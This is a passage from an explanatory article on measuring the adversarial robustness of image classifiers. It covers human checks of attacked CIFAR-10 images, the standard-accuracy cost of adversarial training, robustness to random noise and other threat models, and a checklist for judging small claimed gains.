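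People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If people and GPT-4 correctly labelled every image that the model got right, people would average 90.46% accuracy over the whole attacked test set and GPT-4 would average 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, so the attack seems to have created a picture of another class. Excluding all 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

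The 90% figure is a rough estimate of human performance. Only three people took part, all researchers on the project, and nobody tested them on the other 7,371 images. The attack also targeted the network rather than the people. The people misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the images, which suggests that roughly a third of their mistakes would have occurred without an attack.

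Invalid images matter most for judging how close the top models are to the highest possible score, and less for judging a gain of two points between weaker models. Adjusted scores are also hard to compare between models because the attack on each model produces different images.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes a different objection, that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors can spot almost all the altered images. Detection helps only against an attacker who ignores the detector. Rice and colleagues point out that stronger attacks eventually defeated earlier defences based on detection.

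### The loss of standard accuracy

Most robustness papers give the standard accuracy of the robust model, but few include the accuracy the same network would reach with ordinary training. Bunzel collected this comparison for 186 models on RobustBench. The table shows how far, on average, their standard accuracy falls below that of ordinary models.

| Leaderboard | Robust models | Below the best ordinary model | Below an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture |
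|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.0 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.7 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |

The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, because the best ordinary models often use stronger architectures. But it covers only about half of the models, and Bunzel had to substitute a similar architecture for the rest. These comparisons are also confounded, because the ordinary accuracies come from published papers and software collections with their own training settings, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ group used extra data. The cleanest test would be to train the same network on the same data with and without attacks.

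Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that a share *q* of inputs arrive with a worst-case attack and that all errors are equally costly. If one model has Δ*s* points more standard accuracy and the other has Δ*r* points more robust accuracy, they make equally many errors when

$$q=\frac{\Delta s}{\Delta s+\Delta r}$$

MixedNUTS, a RobustBench entry that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has 95.19% standard and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its standard accuracy is 1.51 points higher than the top robust model's (Δ*s*) and its robust accuracy is 4.00 points lower (Δ*r*), so it makes fewer errors if attackers alter less than 27% of inputs. The best ordinary model has 99.5% standard accuracy. Even if it fails on every attacked image, it makes fewer errors than the top robust model if attackers alter less than about 7% of inputs.

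### Random noise instead of an attack

Some applications face random disturbances rather than attackers. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured probabilistic robustness, the probability that a model keeps its correct prediction when random noise alters the input. They trained 229 models on seven datasets and concluded that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness with little or no overhead, and usually improves it more than methods designed for that purpose.

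Their main score leaves out images that the model gets wrong even without noise. That favours adversarial training, which gets more unaltered images wrong. The last two columns below include those images by multiplying the published score by standard accuracy. All results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the noise limits are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Training | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Predictions kept, noise up to 0.03 | All images correct, noise up to 0.03 | All images correct, noise up to 0.12 |
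|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

With noise up to 0.03, close to the usual attack limit of 8/255, the adversarially trained model keeps the most predictions unchanged but makes the most errors overall. It makes the fewest errors only when the noise is much stronger. Someone worried about mild sensor noise would do better with ordinary training or noise training, even though the models they produce fail completely under AutoAttack.

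The same experiments include another example of a weak attack overstating robustness. One method, CVaR, trains on the highest losses among many random changes to each image. The resulting model had 41.8% accuracy under PGD-10 but 0% under a 20-step attack with a different loss function.

### Attacks outside the training threat model

A model trained against one kind of change may be weak against another. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues at 59.5% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. *Mind the box* (2021) tested what appears to be the same model under ℓ1 attacks. With a limit of 12 on the total change, enough to switch twelve values from 0 to 1, the model kept only 8.3% accuracy, while a model trained against ℓ1 attacks kept 60.3%. Talluri's testing framework therefore attacks each model under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits.

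Adversarial training has mixed effects on accuracy under natural changes to images. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. But adversarial training improves average accuracy across many kinds of corruption. One model by Rebuffi and colleagues scores 82.8% on RobustBench's corruption test, compared with 73.5% for an ordinary model, although it also had extra training data.

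The threat model is harder to define for language models in 2026, because an attacker can rewrite a prompt in countless ways and no limit like 8/255 describes which rewrites count. Developers can train a model on prompts that people or other models wrote to make it misbehave, or on altered versions of its internal values, but it may still fail on a new style of attack. A claimed gain is therefore more convincing if the testers used attacks that were not part of training.

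### A checklist for a two-point gain

Suppose a paper claims that a new loss function raises the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 55% to 57% under 20-step PGD. The 55% comes from an earlier paper. All figures for this paper are invented, but the questions apply to any such claim.

1. **Did both methods use the same settings?** The earlier paper used a weight decay of 0.0002 and the new one uses 0.0005. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, that change alone was worth more than two points. The baseline needs retraining with the same network, data, number of epochs, batch size and weight decay. Suppose it then reaches 56%, which leaves a gain of one point.
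2. **Did both get the same amount of tuning?** If the researchers tried 20 settings for the new loss and only one for the baseline, some of the remaining gain may come from the search. Both methods need a similar number of trials, scored on validation images.
3. **Which checkpoints did they compare?** The paper should give the best and final checkpoints for both methods and say which images it used to choose the best one. A best checkpoint against a final one could produce the whole gain.
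4. **Does the gain survive a stronger attack?** The researchers should run AutoAttack, and an adaptive attack if the method changes how the model computes its output. Suppose AutoAttack gives 52.0% for the baseline and 52.6% for the new loss. The gain is now 0.6 points.
5. **Is the threat model exactly the same?** Some papers round 8/255, which is about 0.0314, down to 0.031. When Pang and colleagues trained and tested TRADES at both limits, AutoAttack accuracy on the same Wide ResNet differed by up to 0.8 points, though some of that may be chance.
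6. **Is the gain larger than the noise?** In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which studies attacks on a few pixels, robust accuracy over three training runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.7 points, depending on the method. If it is 0.5 here, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so a gain of 0.6 could easily be chance. With six runs of each method, that falls to 0.3. The choice of test images adds sampling error, which is about 0.3 points even on the full 10,000 images if the models disagree on 10% of them.
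7. **What does the gain cost?** Suppose standard accuracy falls by 1.2 points. By the formula above, the new loss reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than two thirds of inputs. Extra training time also counts, since the baseline might have used it for a larger network or more generated images.
8. **Does it hold for other changes?** Tests with ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, random noise and common corruptions would show whether the new loss helps beyond the attack used in training. If it helps only at 8/255 under ℓ∞, the paper should limit its claim to that threat model.
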